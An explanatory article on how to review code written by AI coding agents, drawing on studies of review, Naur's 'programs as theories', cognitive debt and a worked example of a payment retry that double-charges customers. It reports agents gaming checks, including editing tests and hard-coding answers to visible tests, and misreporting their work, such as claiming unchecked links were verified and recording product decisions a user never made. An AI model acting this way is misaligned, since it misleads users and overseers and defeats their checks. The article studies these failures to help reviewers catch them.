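# Reviewing AI-generated code: whether catching and repairing model errors requires understanding the whole system

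## Reviewing code and writing code

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change goes into use. Most professional software teams practise it, and until recently the author was nearly always a person. AI models now write a large share of new code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 400,000 changes that OpenAI's Codex proposed on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release. People still approve much of this code, but engineers disagree sharply about how much those people need to understand to catch a model's errors and repair the damage from the ones they miss.

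### From request to running software

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers cancel orders. Someone, often a product manager, adds the request to the team's task list. A careful team expands it into a specification, a statement of what the software should do, written for people or machines to read. For example, customers may cancel until the parcel leaves the warehouse and get the full price back. Specifications rarely cover everything. This one leaves out what happens to a discount voucher, so whoever writes the code will have to decide.

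A developer then takes the task. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The developer creates a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the shared code, edits the files there, and saves the edits in small steps called commits. Most teams also write automated tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. A test for the shop might place an order, cancel it, and check that the refund equals the price. In a practice called continuous integration, a server reruns all the tests each time someone submits a change.

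When the code seems ready, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Colleagues can discuss and approve it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request brings together the description and comments, the commits, the results of the automated checks, and the diff. Reviewers mostly look at the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. For the shop, the diff might be thirty lines in two files.

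The diff does not show the rest of the program. The unchanged code may include a nightly job that sends every paid order to the warehouse. If that job checks for payment but ignores the new "cancelled" mark, the shop will ship goods it has already refunded, even though each of the thirty lines looks right. Kamalı and colleagues write that reviewers easily spot an obvious error inside the diff but have far more trouble predicting side effects in distant parts of the system.

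The reviewer can approve the change, reject it, or ask for revisions, in which case the developer adds commits and the cycle repeats. After approval, someone merges the branch into the shared code. The team then deploys the new version by installing it on the machines that serve customers. Some teams deploy within minutes of a merge, while others, especially in regulated industries, require several more approvals first.

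A coding agent is an AI model that reads a project, edits its files, runs commands and works through a task in many steps. It can do nearly everything between a person's short written request and their review of the diff. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that researches the repository (the store of a project's code and history), drafts a plan, changes the code on a branch, runs the tests in a temporary environment, writes the commit messages and, if the user wants, opens the pull request.

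The developer who starts a coding agent could be considered either the author of the resulting change or its reviewer, and the choice affects even simple statistics. In public GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests had no reviewer except the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, the comparison between agents and humans reverses. The researchers also found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes. Most merged agent-written changes were therefore getting some human review by then, but how independent that review is remains unclear.

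GitHub's rules lean towards treating the person who asks Copilot for a change as an author of it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, that person's approval does not count and another reviewer must approve the change. When GitHub introduced the pull request in 2008, a change could not be merged until another developer had approved it, a design that GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* credits with building accountability into software work. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that, from September 2026, administrators can let an AI reviewer's approval satisfy the requirement. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. If a project requires only one approval and enables the setting, a developer's change can enter the shared code without a second person having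 read it.

### What review was for

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM described code inspections. These were meetings to find errors before testing began, with a moderator, assigned roles and checklists. Inspections were slow, and later research summarised by Kamalı and colleagues found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing alone and few in the meeting. Teams moved to lighter reviews, first by email and then through web tools.

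In *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), an early Google employee who had introduced code review there recalled that its main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. In this account, review also meant that more than one person would know each piece of code, and finding bugs was a welcome extra. By the time of the study, Google's reviews had become very light, with a median change of 24 lines and usually one reviewer. All 44 engineers who answered a survey about a change they had just put through review called code review at Google valuable, though only two said the comments had found a bug.

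The most detailed evidence on why programmers review code comes from a study at Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most popular motive, and 44 percent of the programmers ranked it first. Another 39 percent ranked tidier and more readable code first. Respondents also named finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, knowing what colleagues were doing, and sharing ownership of the code.

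The comments did not match the survey. Only 14 percent, or 78 comments, concerned defects, about half as many as concerned tidiness. Most of the 78 dealt with small logic errors such as a wrong condition, and six raised a high-level problem. Counting comments understates what review achieves, because it misses the errors that authors fix beforehand knowing a colleague will look. Even so, Bacchelli and Bird warned teams against relying on review to catch deep faults.

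They attributed the gap to the understanding that review requires. After tidying, the most common comments were questions about what a change did and why, along with the answers. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding of the change than any other purpose of review. Ninety-one percent said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, typically deeper and more likely to concern subtle errors. These are programmers' opinions about their own work, from one company in 2012, and nobody in the study planted errors to see who would find them. But the respondents agreed to an unusual degree, and their behavior was consistent with their answers. When the written description left them confused, reviewers emailed the change's author or, between a fifth and two fifths of the time, talked to the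 author in person.

Edward Yang (ezyang), in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (December 2025), bases an account of code review on conversations of this kind. Yang works on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and both submits and reviews changes that language models largely wrote. Models tend to write over-defensive code, adding checks for situations that a system-wide rule already excludes. Yang points out that a reviewer who only wanted the checks removed could paste the complaint straight into the model. The reviewer comments to the human author because that person either did not read the output or does not share the reviewer's understanding of the system. Once the two agree on the rule, the author can correct the model without help, and the reviewer need never see that kind of mistake again.

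Yang argues that review would have a purpose even if models stopped making mistakes, because a team would still have to agree on what its software should do. Yang also expects a lot from whoever submits the code. Yang will not submit a fix that is hard to follow, and tells the model to try another way until the diff is obviously correct.

### The missing test of understanding

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), the software-engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that a programmer working unaided on a non-trivial task in unfamiliar code must first understand the code. Without that understanding, the attempt usually fails, and the failure is obvious. Spinellis calls this a "built-in control gate". Reviewing a generated change that has already passed its automated tests involves no such gate, so a reviewer can approve a change they mistakenly believe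 they understand.

A developer who adds cancellation to the shop's program by hand must find out where it records an order's state and which other parts read that state, and will quite likely discover the nightly warehouse job while doing so. A reviewer who receives the thirty finished lines can find every one of them sensible without learning that the job exists.

The reviewer therefore has to judge both the code and their own understanding of it. Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people are poor at judging their own understanding, and adds that models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty, and that people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily. These problems lead to the essay's main claim, that working with AI requires a better understanding of the system than working without it.

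Programmers have long got code to run without fully understanding it, by copying and trial and error, which Spinellis dismisses as hacking that seldom gets far. Approving a colleague's code never required proof of understanding either. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird of reviewers who had commented on formatting and missed security problems. But even when a colleague's code was reviewed carelessly, its author had usually understood the change well enough to make it work. When an agent writes the code and the reviewer skims it, there may be nobody who understands it that well. This is the more important half of the argument, and it doesn't depend on the psychology.

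The claim that reviewers need more understanding is harder to accept as it stands. Without a gate, reviewers cannot easily tell whether they understand a change, but how much they need to understand depends on what other checks the change goes through before it reaches customers. Spinellis is right if the tests are thin, because the reviewer then has to know everything they would have learned by writing the code. Perhaps less understanding is enough when the tests are very thorough.

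### An author with no memory of the work

A human author also remains useful after the merge. The colleague who wrote the cancellation code can explain a year later why vouchers expire on cancellation and which simpler design failed. A coding agent normally can't do this. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, the text a model can take into account at once. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

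The first thing a reviewer of generated code loses is the reason for the change. In the 3,100 blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, practitioners complain that no person formed the intent behind generated code, so there is nobody to ask. The reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose from the code and then judge the code against that reconstruction. Agarwal and colleagues propose that this makes review slower, less effective and more dispiriting. Their proposal reflects what engineers believe, and the effects have yet to be measured.

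"No memory" is not quite accurate. Claude Code loads instruction files that people write and notes that it has written itself, and Copilot has a similar optional memory. Copilot's work also leaves logs, and a complete log may well preserve more than a colleague remembers after a year. Anyone can also ask a new session to explain old code, but unless the reasons were recorded, the answer will be a new interpretation of the code.

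GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that an agent has no information about a team's past incidents or about operational limits missing from the repository, and tells reviewers that supplying this context is their job. A review comment can also help a junior colleague improve every later change, but an agent won't carry it past the current diff unless someone saves the lesson in a file.

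The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), describes how a team can lose its shared understanding of a system. Changing another group's storage code used to mean reading it, asking its owners questions, and perhaps negotiating with a third group that depended on it. Ronacher grants that much of this was waste, but says some of it helped people pass on their understanding and find out whether they still agreed. Ronacher argues that with agents, a team can keep building after its shared understanding has collapsed, without any immediate failure to warn it. Engineers have begun to call the resulting gap in understanding cognitive debt.

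Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, starts from much the same weakness but reaches the opposite conclusion. Monperrus argues that people rubber-stamp generated code because it looks correct and the tests pass, so their approval provides no real assurance and they should stop reviewing routine changes. Independent agents would review those changes instead, and would write explanations and update documentation at every merge. Humans would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person. The paper is a position statement without an experiment of its own, and Monperrus concedes that teams would lose informal conversation and need mentoring or pair programming to replace it.

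Spinellis and Monperrus agree that skimming a plausible diff protects nobody. Engineers propose different remedies. Some want reviewers to have end-to-end understanding, which means knowing how a request travels through code, stored data, other services and operations well enough to predict what a change will do. Others would check the software's behaviour rigorously without reading the code, and a third group would read closely only where a failure would do serious damage. The groups disagree about whether catching model errors, and repairing those that get through, requires a person who understands the whole system.

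## How a reviewer checks a generated change

How much a reviewer needs to understand depends partly on which errors the review must catch. Real Python's *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently* advises reviewers to focus on the places where coding agents are most likely to be wrong, and several recent studies suggest where those are.

### What goes wrong in generated code

The largest collection of errors is probably the least useful to a reviewer. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gathered 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust for contest-style problems. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile, often because of a missing import or an undeclared variable, and the other 34,057 hit an error while running. A coding agent that compiles its work and runs the tests will usually fix such errors before anyone else sees them.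 The models were also small or old by current standards, and the best known were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The finding that the programs often lacked basic checks on their input and memory use still deserves a reviewer's attention, because a program that never checks how much text it is about to read compiles and works until someone sends it too much.

Nogueira and colleagues left out logic errors, where a program runs normally but gives the wrong answer. These are the errors a reviewer most needs to find. In the online shop, a logic error might refund a cancelled order at today's price instead of the price the customer paid. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and found that researchers most often report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs such as crashes. They also describe a survey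 of 34 practitioners and researchers, who considered syntax errors easy to diagnose. The hard cases came from misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions, and forgotten edge cases, which are unusual situations the code must also handle. People make these mistakes too, so experience reviewing colleagues' code also helps with reviewing generated code.

Some faults do no harm at first. An agent that doesn't find the shop's existing refund function may write a second one, and both may be correct when the change is merged. If the tax rules change a year later and someone updates only one of them, refunds that use the other will be wrong. Agents also edit tests. If an old test checks for a full refund and the agent's new code holds back the value of a voucher, the agent can make the test pass by correcting the code or by changing the expected amount. The reviewer sees a green tick either way.

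Other errors concern what the code is supposed to do in the first place. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and used a language model to pick out 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something. Human checkers judged 93 percent of a sample of these to be genuine. The categories overlap:

| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes |
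| --- | --- |
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It reported its own work inaccurately | 23% |
| The code was faulty | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 12% |
| It did things nobody had asked for | 10% |

In 44 percent of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent had filled it with something plausible. Requirements that nobody chose get into a program this way. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a list that kept loading as the user scrolled.

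The table shows shares of complaints, and developers complain only about problems they notice. They may also fix small coding errors without telling the agent, so faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of complaints fell. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of them, while violated instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share. If that continues, reviewers will need to spend a larger part of their time checking whether a change is what the team asked for.

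Early laboratory work found weaknesses in about 40 percent of the code that GitHub's Copilot suggested for security-sensitive tasks. In more recent field data, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found signs of security weaknesses less often in agents' pull requests than in human ones. The study collected 37,623 pull requests by five coding agents and by people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. In the 8,933 that suited the analysis, a program searched the added lines for patterns typical of eight classes of weakness, such as passwords written directly into the code. It found at least one in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. No class was over-represented in the agents' pooled code, and two were significantly rarer there than in human code.

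The pooled figure combines agents with very different rates. Claude Code's rate was 9.5 percent, although its sample was small and its pull requests were about eight times the usual size. Codex supplied well over half of the agents' pull requests in the analysis and had one of the lowest rates. A more important limitation for review is that the method searches only added lines, so it cannot detect a missing check, such as one for whether a customer is allowed to see an invoice. Kraishan acknowledges that the method misses flaws that depend on context. The study is good evidence that these agents, taken together, did not add obviously dangerous lines more often than people did, but it does not show how often they omitted a check.

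### Features that work alone but not together

A program can pass a separate test for every feature and still fail as soon as someone uses two features at once. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how often this happens. They gave coding agents 30 programs to build from scratch, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). For each one the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked a single feature. The researchers kept back a second set that combined the same features the way a real user would. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that truly met the specification would pass both sets. The measure is a simple subtraction:

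gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and each piece worked on its own. But the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. A query for employees by department, with the department names in a second table, would have returned an error. A reviewer who read each piece separately would find nothing wrong and could approve them all.

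The gap grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. In programs under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points. In programs over 25,000 lines, it was 100 points, meaning that an agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. The researchers' explanation is that the number of possible interactions between parts grows much faster than the number of tests for single features. Size predicted the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21), because some small programs had intricate interactions and some large ones divided neatly into independent parts.

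The researchers call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. The term suggests deliberate cheating, which occurred but was rare. In one case, an agent asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of the right answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The automated search meant to keep the best version ranked this table above a genuine compiler from earlier in the same run because the table scored higher. Far more often, the gap arose because the agent had built parts that did not fit together or had missed edge cases, so a reviewer who looks only for cheating will miss most of the problems.

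When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, which included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Building a whole program is also a different job from changing thirty lines of an existing one, but those thirty lines still have to work with features the agent did not write and may not have read, so the same kind of failure can occur.

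### When the agent says it has finished

A pull request normally comes with a description, and when an agent writes it, the agent is reporting on its own work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined how far such reports can be trusted. It used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to judge transcripts of real coding sessions for "overselling", which meant that a reasonable user reading only the agent's messages would think the work more complete or better tested than the transcript showed. The three forms of overselling were presenting something uncertain as certain, leaving out errors, and reporting work or checks that had never happened.

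In SWE-chat, a public collection, the judge found overselling in 34.7 percent of 4,788 sessions and rated 1.8 percent of the sessions severe. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7 percent and 0.1 percent. In a typical mild case, an agent listed a new link on a web page as "verified working" although the page required a login and the agent had never seen it. In one severe case, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, and every reply was empty. The agent then wrote a list of product decisions the user had supposedly made and saved it in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

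The sixfold difference between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what. Rates also varied widely by model, but Transluce warns against comparing them because the models did different work. The judge counted a misleading statement even if the agent later corrected it, so some of these users were eventually informed correctly. But the judge had only the transcript, so it could miss false claims that checking the code would have revealed. Inaccurate reporting also caused 23 percent of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected, but some of their sessions came from SWE-chat too, so this evidence is only partly independent.

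Even an accurate report does little to help the reviewer decide where to look. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues ran workshops with 17 practitioners on reviewing large generated changes. They point out that a model presents risky code as confidently as safe code. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), an account of the same project, notes that a reviewer roughly knows a colleague's strong and weak areas, by contrast.

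### An example: retrying a payment

In an invented example, a shop takes 100,000 card payments a day. Its checkout program sends each charge to a payment company and waits ten seconds for a reply. If none arrives, the customer sees an error message. A product manager asks for fewer failed checkouts, and a coding agent adds a retry that resends the charge when a payment times out. The diff contains twelve lines of code and a new test. In the test, a stand-in for the payment company ignores the first request and accepts the second, and the order ends up paid. All the tests pass.

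A timeout shows only that no reply arrived. The payment company may never have received the request, or it may have taken the money and the reply was lost. The shop's finance team dealt with this problem years ago with a nightly job, kept in a separate repository that the agent never opened. The job checks the payment company's records for each of the day's timed-out payments, then marks the order as paid if the company took the money and charges the card if it did not. Every customer therefore paid once before the agent's change.

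After the change, a customer whose money has already gone pays again. Suppose 0.2 percent of payments time out after the company has taken the money:

100,000 × 0.002 = 200

If each of these payments belongs to a different customer and the second charge goes through, at least 200 customers pay twice each day. The nightly job, which is still running, can add more double charges. The checkout program records every timed-out attempt for the job, even when the attempt took no money and the retry then charged the card successfully. Because the original attempt is still unpaid, the job charges the card again.

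Anyone who has worked with payments will be suspicious of code that repeats a charge, but a reviewer can't tell from the twelve changed lines whether this retry is safe. Payment companies commonly let a shop attach a reference to each charge and ignore a second charge with the same reference. In this shop, an unchanged function elsewhere in the file creates the reference. If it used the order number, both attempts would carry the same reference and the company would ignore the second. Instead, it creates a new reference for every attempt, so the company would treat the retry as a new charge. This is a non-local error, meaning one that depends on code, data or behaviour outside the changed lines.

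### The checks, step by step

The procedure below combines engineers' advice with what reviewers say they do. Neither proves that it catches more errors than ordinary reading, but there is at least some agreement among practitioners that AI-written code needs stricter checks. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For AI-written ones, 61 percent said they required more evidence, and 44 percent would block approval while some uncertainty remained, compared with 19 percent for human-written ones.

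Before looking at any code, the reviewer writes down what the change should do. Two or three sentences are enough if they cover the awkward cases. A reviewer who reads plausible code first can easily mistake what it does for what it should do. The note also helps the reviewer spot invented requirements, because anything in the change that the note doesn't mention needs a reason. For example, if a product manager asks only for fewer failed checkouts, the reviewer might write "after a timeout, the customer still pays exactly once" and then check the code for that.

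The reviewer next checks whether the agent has loosened any existing tests, for example by removing a check or altering an expected value, and whether the specification justifies it. Then the reviewer compares the new tests with the note. The retry's test checks that the order ends up paid but doesn't count the charges. Its stand-in for the payment company also stops responding without first taking the money, so the test misses the case that harms customers. The reviewer can see these problems in the diff, provided they wrote "exactly once" beforehand and notice that nothing tests it.

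The reviewer turns to the code only after this, opening each file in full alongside the diff. *How I Review LLM-generated Code* describes trusting diffs from colleagues but not from models, after too many reasonable-looking changes proved wrong. A diff doesn't show the places that the model failed to update, or the comments on functions that the new code calls. The review it describes therefore involves downloading the branch and moving around the files in an editor. Practitioners in workshops run by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues arrived at a similar order, starting with an overview of the change, then reading whole files, then individual passages. In the payment example, the full file shows that every attempt gets a new reference, and it includes the line that records timed-out payments for later. While the files are open, the reviewer can also search for a function that already does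 what the new code does.

The reviewer then lists everything that calls the changed code and everything that reads or writes the same stored data. Most code editors can list the callers within one project in seconds. Finding what uses the stored data takes more work, because a separate program can read the same table without calling any of the project's functions. In the checkout repository, the reviewer finds code that writes the list of timed-out payments and none that reads it. The shop presumably keeps the list for somebody, so the reviewer searches the company's other repositories or asks the finance team, and finds the nightly job.

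The reviewer then follows one request from start to finish, noting what each part of the system has recorded. *Understanding the AI-generated code you ship* uses a small program to show why this works. The program greets users and saves each greeting for reuse, but it stores them under the user's name alone. If a user asks for English and then for Spanish, the stored English greeting comes back. A test that makes a single request will always pass, so finding the fault requires following two requests in sequence. The article suggests asking an AI assistant to trace the request first and then comparing its account with the code. A check that the assistant mentions but the code never performs is worth investigating.

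For an order of 40 euros, the trace looks like this:

| Event | Checkout program's record | Taken from the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program sends the first charge | Waiting | €0 |
| Payment company takes the money, but its reply never arrives | Waiting | €40 |
| Ten seconds pass | First attempt timed out | €40 |
| Program retries with a new reference and the company accepts | Order paid | €80 |
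| Nightly job asks about the first attempt and learns that it went through | Order paid | €80 |

The shop's final record of the order is correct, so nothing in it would alert anyone. The first sign of trouble would probably come when a customer read a bank statement.

The reviewer next asks what should have changed but did not, which is easy to forget because the diff shows only what changed. In the cancellation example, this question leads the reviewer to the nightly job that sends out paid orders. In the retry example, the reviewer can reason that the shop has had timeouts for as long as it has taken cards, so some part of the system must already handle them. A change to timeout handling should involve that part, but this one does not change it.

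After that the reviewer runs the code. Real Python recommends using automated tools, including the project's tests and scanners for common security problems, before any close reading, so that people don't have to look for problems a tool can find. The agent may already have reported that everything passes, but given the figures on overselling, the reviewer should check the test server's own results. To learn anything new about the retry, the reviewer has to change the test conditions by making the stand-in accept the charge, withhold its reply, and count the charges it receives.

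Running the code is most useful when the reviewer is looking for a counterexample, a specific case where the change does the wrong thing. The search goes better if the reviewer assumes one exists. Good places to look are empty or enormous inputs, events that happen twice or in the wrong order, and operations that stop halfway. For AI-written changes, 55 percent of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written ones. Fewer were satisfied by the extent of the tests, and they were more likely to rewrite part of the logic themselves when checking difficult code. For the retry, the counterexample is a charge that succeeds but whose reply doesn't arrive. A test that reproduces this case and expects exactly one charge fails on the agent's code, which is more persuasive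 than a comment about the general dangers of retries.

Finally, the reviewer closes the agent's description and explains the change unaided, covering what it does, why it is safe, and what else it affects. *Understanding the AI-generated code you ship* adds two harder questions: what modification someone is likely to want next, and where to look if the present behaviour turns out to be wrong. In Spinellis's account, getting code to work tests whether a programmer understands it. Explaining a generated change partly restores that test, but it is a weaker one because a fluent explanation can be wrong. A reviewer might say, "The payment failed, so the program tries again", and sound convincing but be wrong about the one fact on which the change depends. The explanation is more reliable if the reviewer gives it to someone who knows the payment system, or uses it to predict the result of a test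 before running it.

The procedure could easily take an hour for twelve lines of code, and no team can spend that long on every change. Its steps also require different amounts of knowledge. To find the 200 double charges, a reviewer only needs to know that a payment can go through without a reply, which is true of payments in general. To find the additional charges, the reviewer needs to know about the nightly job. Someone who has worked with the finance team would think of it at once, while a newcomer with access to a single repository would have to notice that nobody seems to read the list of timed-out payments, and then ask the right person. Knowing about the job also helps the reviewer decide what to do, because the job already settles these payments correctly and the shop may need only a clearer message to the customer instead of a retry.

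## The case for understanding the whole system

Engineers who want reviewers to understand the whole system believe that much of what matters about a program is knowledge in people's heads, like the finance team's knowledge of the nightly job. They argue that a team that loses this knowledge will eventually be unable to check or repair its own software, an idea that is about forty years old.

### Programs as theories

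The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the classic case for understanding the whole system in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while they work, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, borrowing the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

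According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the outside world each piece of the program deals with, explain why each piece is the way it is, and, when someone asks for a change, see which existing feature it resembles and therefore where it belongs. In the online shop, such a programmer would know that the list of timed-out payments exists because replies get lost, and would see that a request for fewer failed checkouts is partly about that list.

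Documents can record many of these answers, but Naur thought they could not record all of them, because some depend on recognising similarity. A student who has memorised Newton's laws does not yet have Newton's theory. The student must also be able to see that the theory applies to both a pendulum and a planet, and to recognise new cases. Naur held that no list of criteria can settle which new situations count as similar, just as nobody can write down what makes two faces or two tunes alike. Programmers have to make such judgements all the time when they change a program.

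Naur supported this with two cases. In one, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity, instead of using facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Group A spotted this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but shapeless additions had made it useless.

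The other case involved finding faults in a system of about 200,000 lines, which a company sold for monitoring factories and adapted to each site. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years, starting during its design. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the company, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

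Only the compiler decayed, and both cases are anecdotes from Naur's own experience or from people who were there. Neither includes a comparison with a team that had better documents. In the same paper, Naur dismisses the reported successes of various programming methods because nobody had tested the methods in controlled experiments, and his two cases don't meet that standard either. Still, in both cases capable, motivated people had the relevant pages and missed the point of the design, and a supporter of documentation has to explain why.

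Naur described a program as dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, and it is recognizable as dead only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and advised new teams to consider discarding the old code and solving the problem afresh.

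The weakest step in Naur's argument is his conclusion that only people can hold a program's theory. In 1985 computers mostly followed rules that people had written, so it was natural to suppose that knowledge which can't be put into rules must belong to people. But language models learn from examples, and software now recognises faces, one of Naur's own examples of a similarity without criteria. His argument gives good reason to think that documents alone aren't enough to convey a program's theory, but it leaves open whether a coding agent could acquire one. Agents usually start each session afresh, which is a practical obstacle rather than a philosophical one.

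### Cognitive debt

In February 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, applied Naur's idea to AI-written software. Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey distinguished this from "cognitive debt", which is in developers' minds rather than in the code. Even when a model writes clean, easily understood code, the team can lose track of what the program is meant to do and how to change it.

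Storey had watched this happen in an entrepreneurship course, where student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them further, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

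This is one team, and it had both problems at once, so nobody can say how far it would have got with tidier code. Storey attributes the trouble to speed and does not mention whether AI had written the code. The story shows that a team can lose its understanding of a program within two months, but not whether AI makes this more common, which experiments have now examined.

Storey proposes that at least one person on a team fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, that teams record why they changed something as well as what they changed, and that they meet regularly to rebuild their shared understanding. Early signs of cognitive debt include developers hesitating to touch the code and a team depending on one or two people's memories. A week later, Storey answered critics, including Michael Würsch, who had argued that cognitive debt is simply what happens when engineers neglect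 specifications, reviews and documentation. Storey agreed in principle, but replied that AI makes new code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams must deliberately hold back for their understanding to keep up.

Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, defines the same gap as the difference between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. Osmani puts more weight on review. Senior engineers could once read code faster than junior engineers could write it, so review kept pace and spread knowledge. Now junior engineers can generate code faster than senior engineers can review it. Approval used to imply that somebody had understood a change, and organisations still treat it that way. Their usual measures, such as the number of merged changes and the share of code that tests cover, can look excellent while understanding falls.

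If that is right, the debt is also hard to study, because a team with a lot of it looks the same as a healthy one until something goes wrong. Osmani is confident that the debt always causes problems eventually, but some software is discarded before that happens.

Osmani's case against relying on tests is stronger. Nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought of, such as Osmani's example of an item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it across the screen. When an agent changes how a program behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match, the tests cannot show whether those updates were right. Specifications leave gaps too, and Osmani points out that a specification detailed enough to close them all would more or less be the program, written in a language that computers can't run.

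### Does the code do what was asked?

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, make the point about specifications more sharply. Jan Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results are easy to check, from fuzzy ones, whose results take judgement to check. Contest programming is crisp because the organisers' tests settle whether a solution is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, gives writing the code for an experiment as another example.

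According to a 2026 reply, this classification is a mistake. Experiment code resembles contest code but comes without the organisers' tests, so somebody has to decide whether it does what the researcher intended. No specification covers everything that decision depends on. Security, speed and reliability often conflict, and the right trade-off depends on design details that nobody has worked out when the specification is written. In research code, the unstated requirements may include keeping rounding errors small or handling data that nearly all fall into one category. A good programmer notices such questions while writing the code and raises them with whoever asked for it. Theoretical work is an exception in this argument, because researchers can state a result in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check the proof. But most safety research consists of experiments on trained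 models, with specifications written in ordinary prose.

One line of this research asks whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Researchers train a strong model on a weak model's answers and calculate how much of the difference between the two it makes up:

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

In an invented experiment with 1,000 questions, the weak model gets 600 right. The strong model gets 800 right after training on correct answers and 700 after training on the weak model's answers, so training on weak answers recovers 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5, of the gap. Now suppose an agent wrote scoring code that leaves out any answer it can't read. If the strong model trained on weak answers gave 80 unreadable answers and the others gave none, its score becomes 700 out of 920, about 76 percent. The gap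 recovered rises to roughly 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8, which makes a mediocre method look very good. Tests that check whether the data load and the scores fall between 0 and 100 will pass. The specification required accuracy but didn't cover unreadable answers, so only someone who sees the line that drops them and knows why it matters will object.

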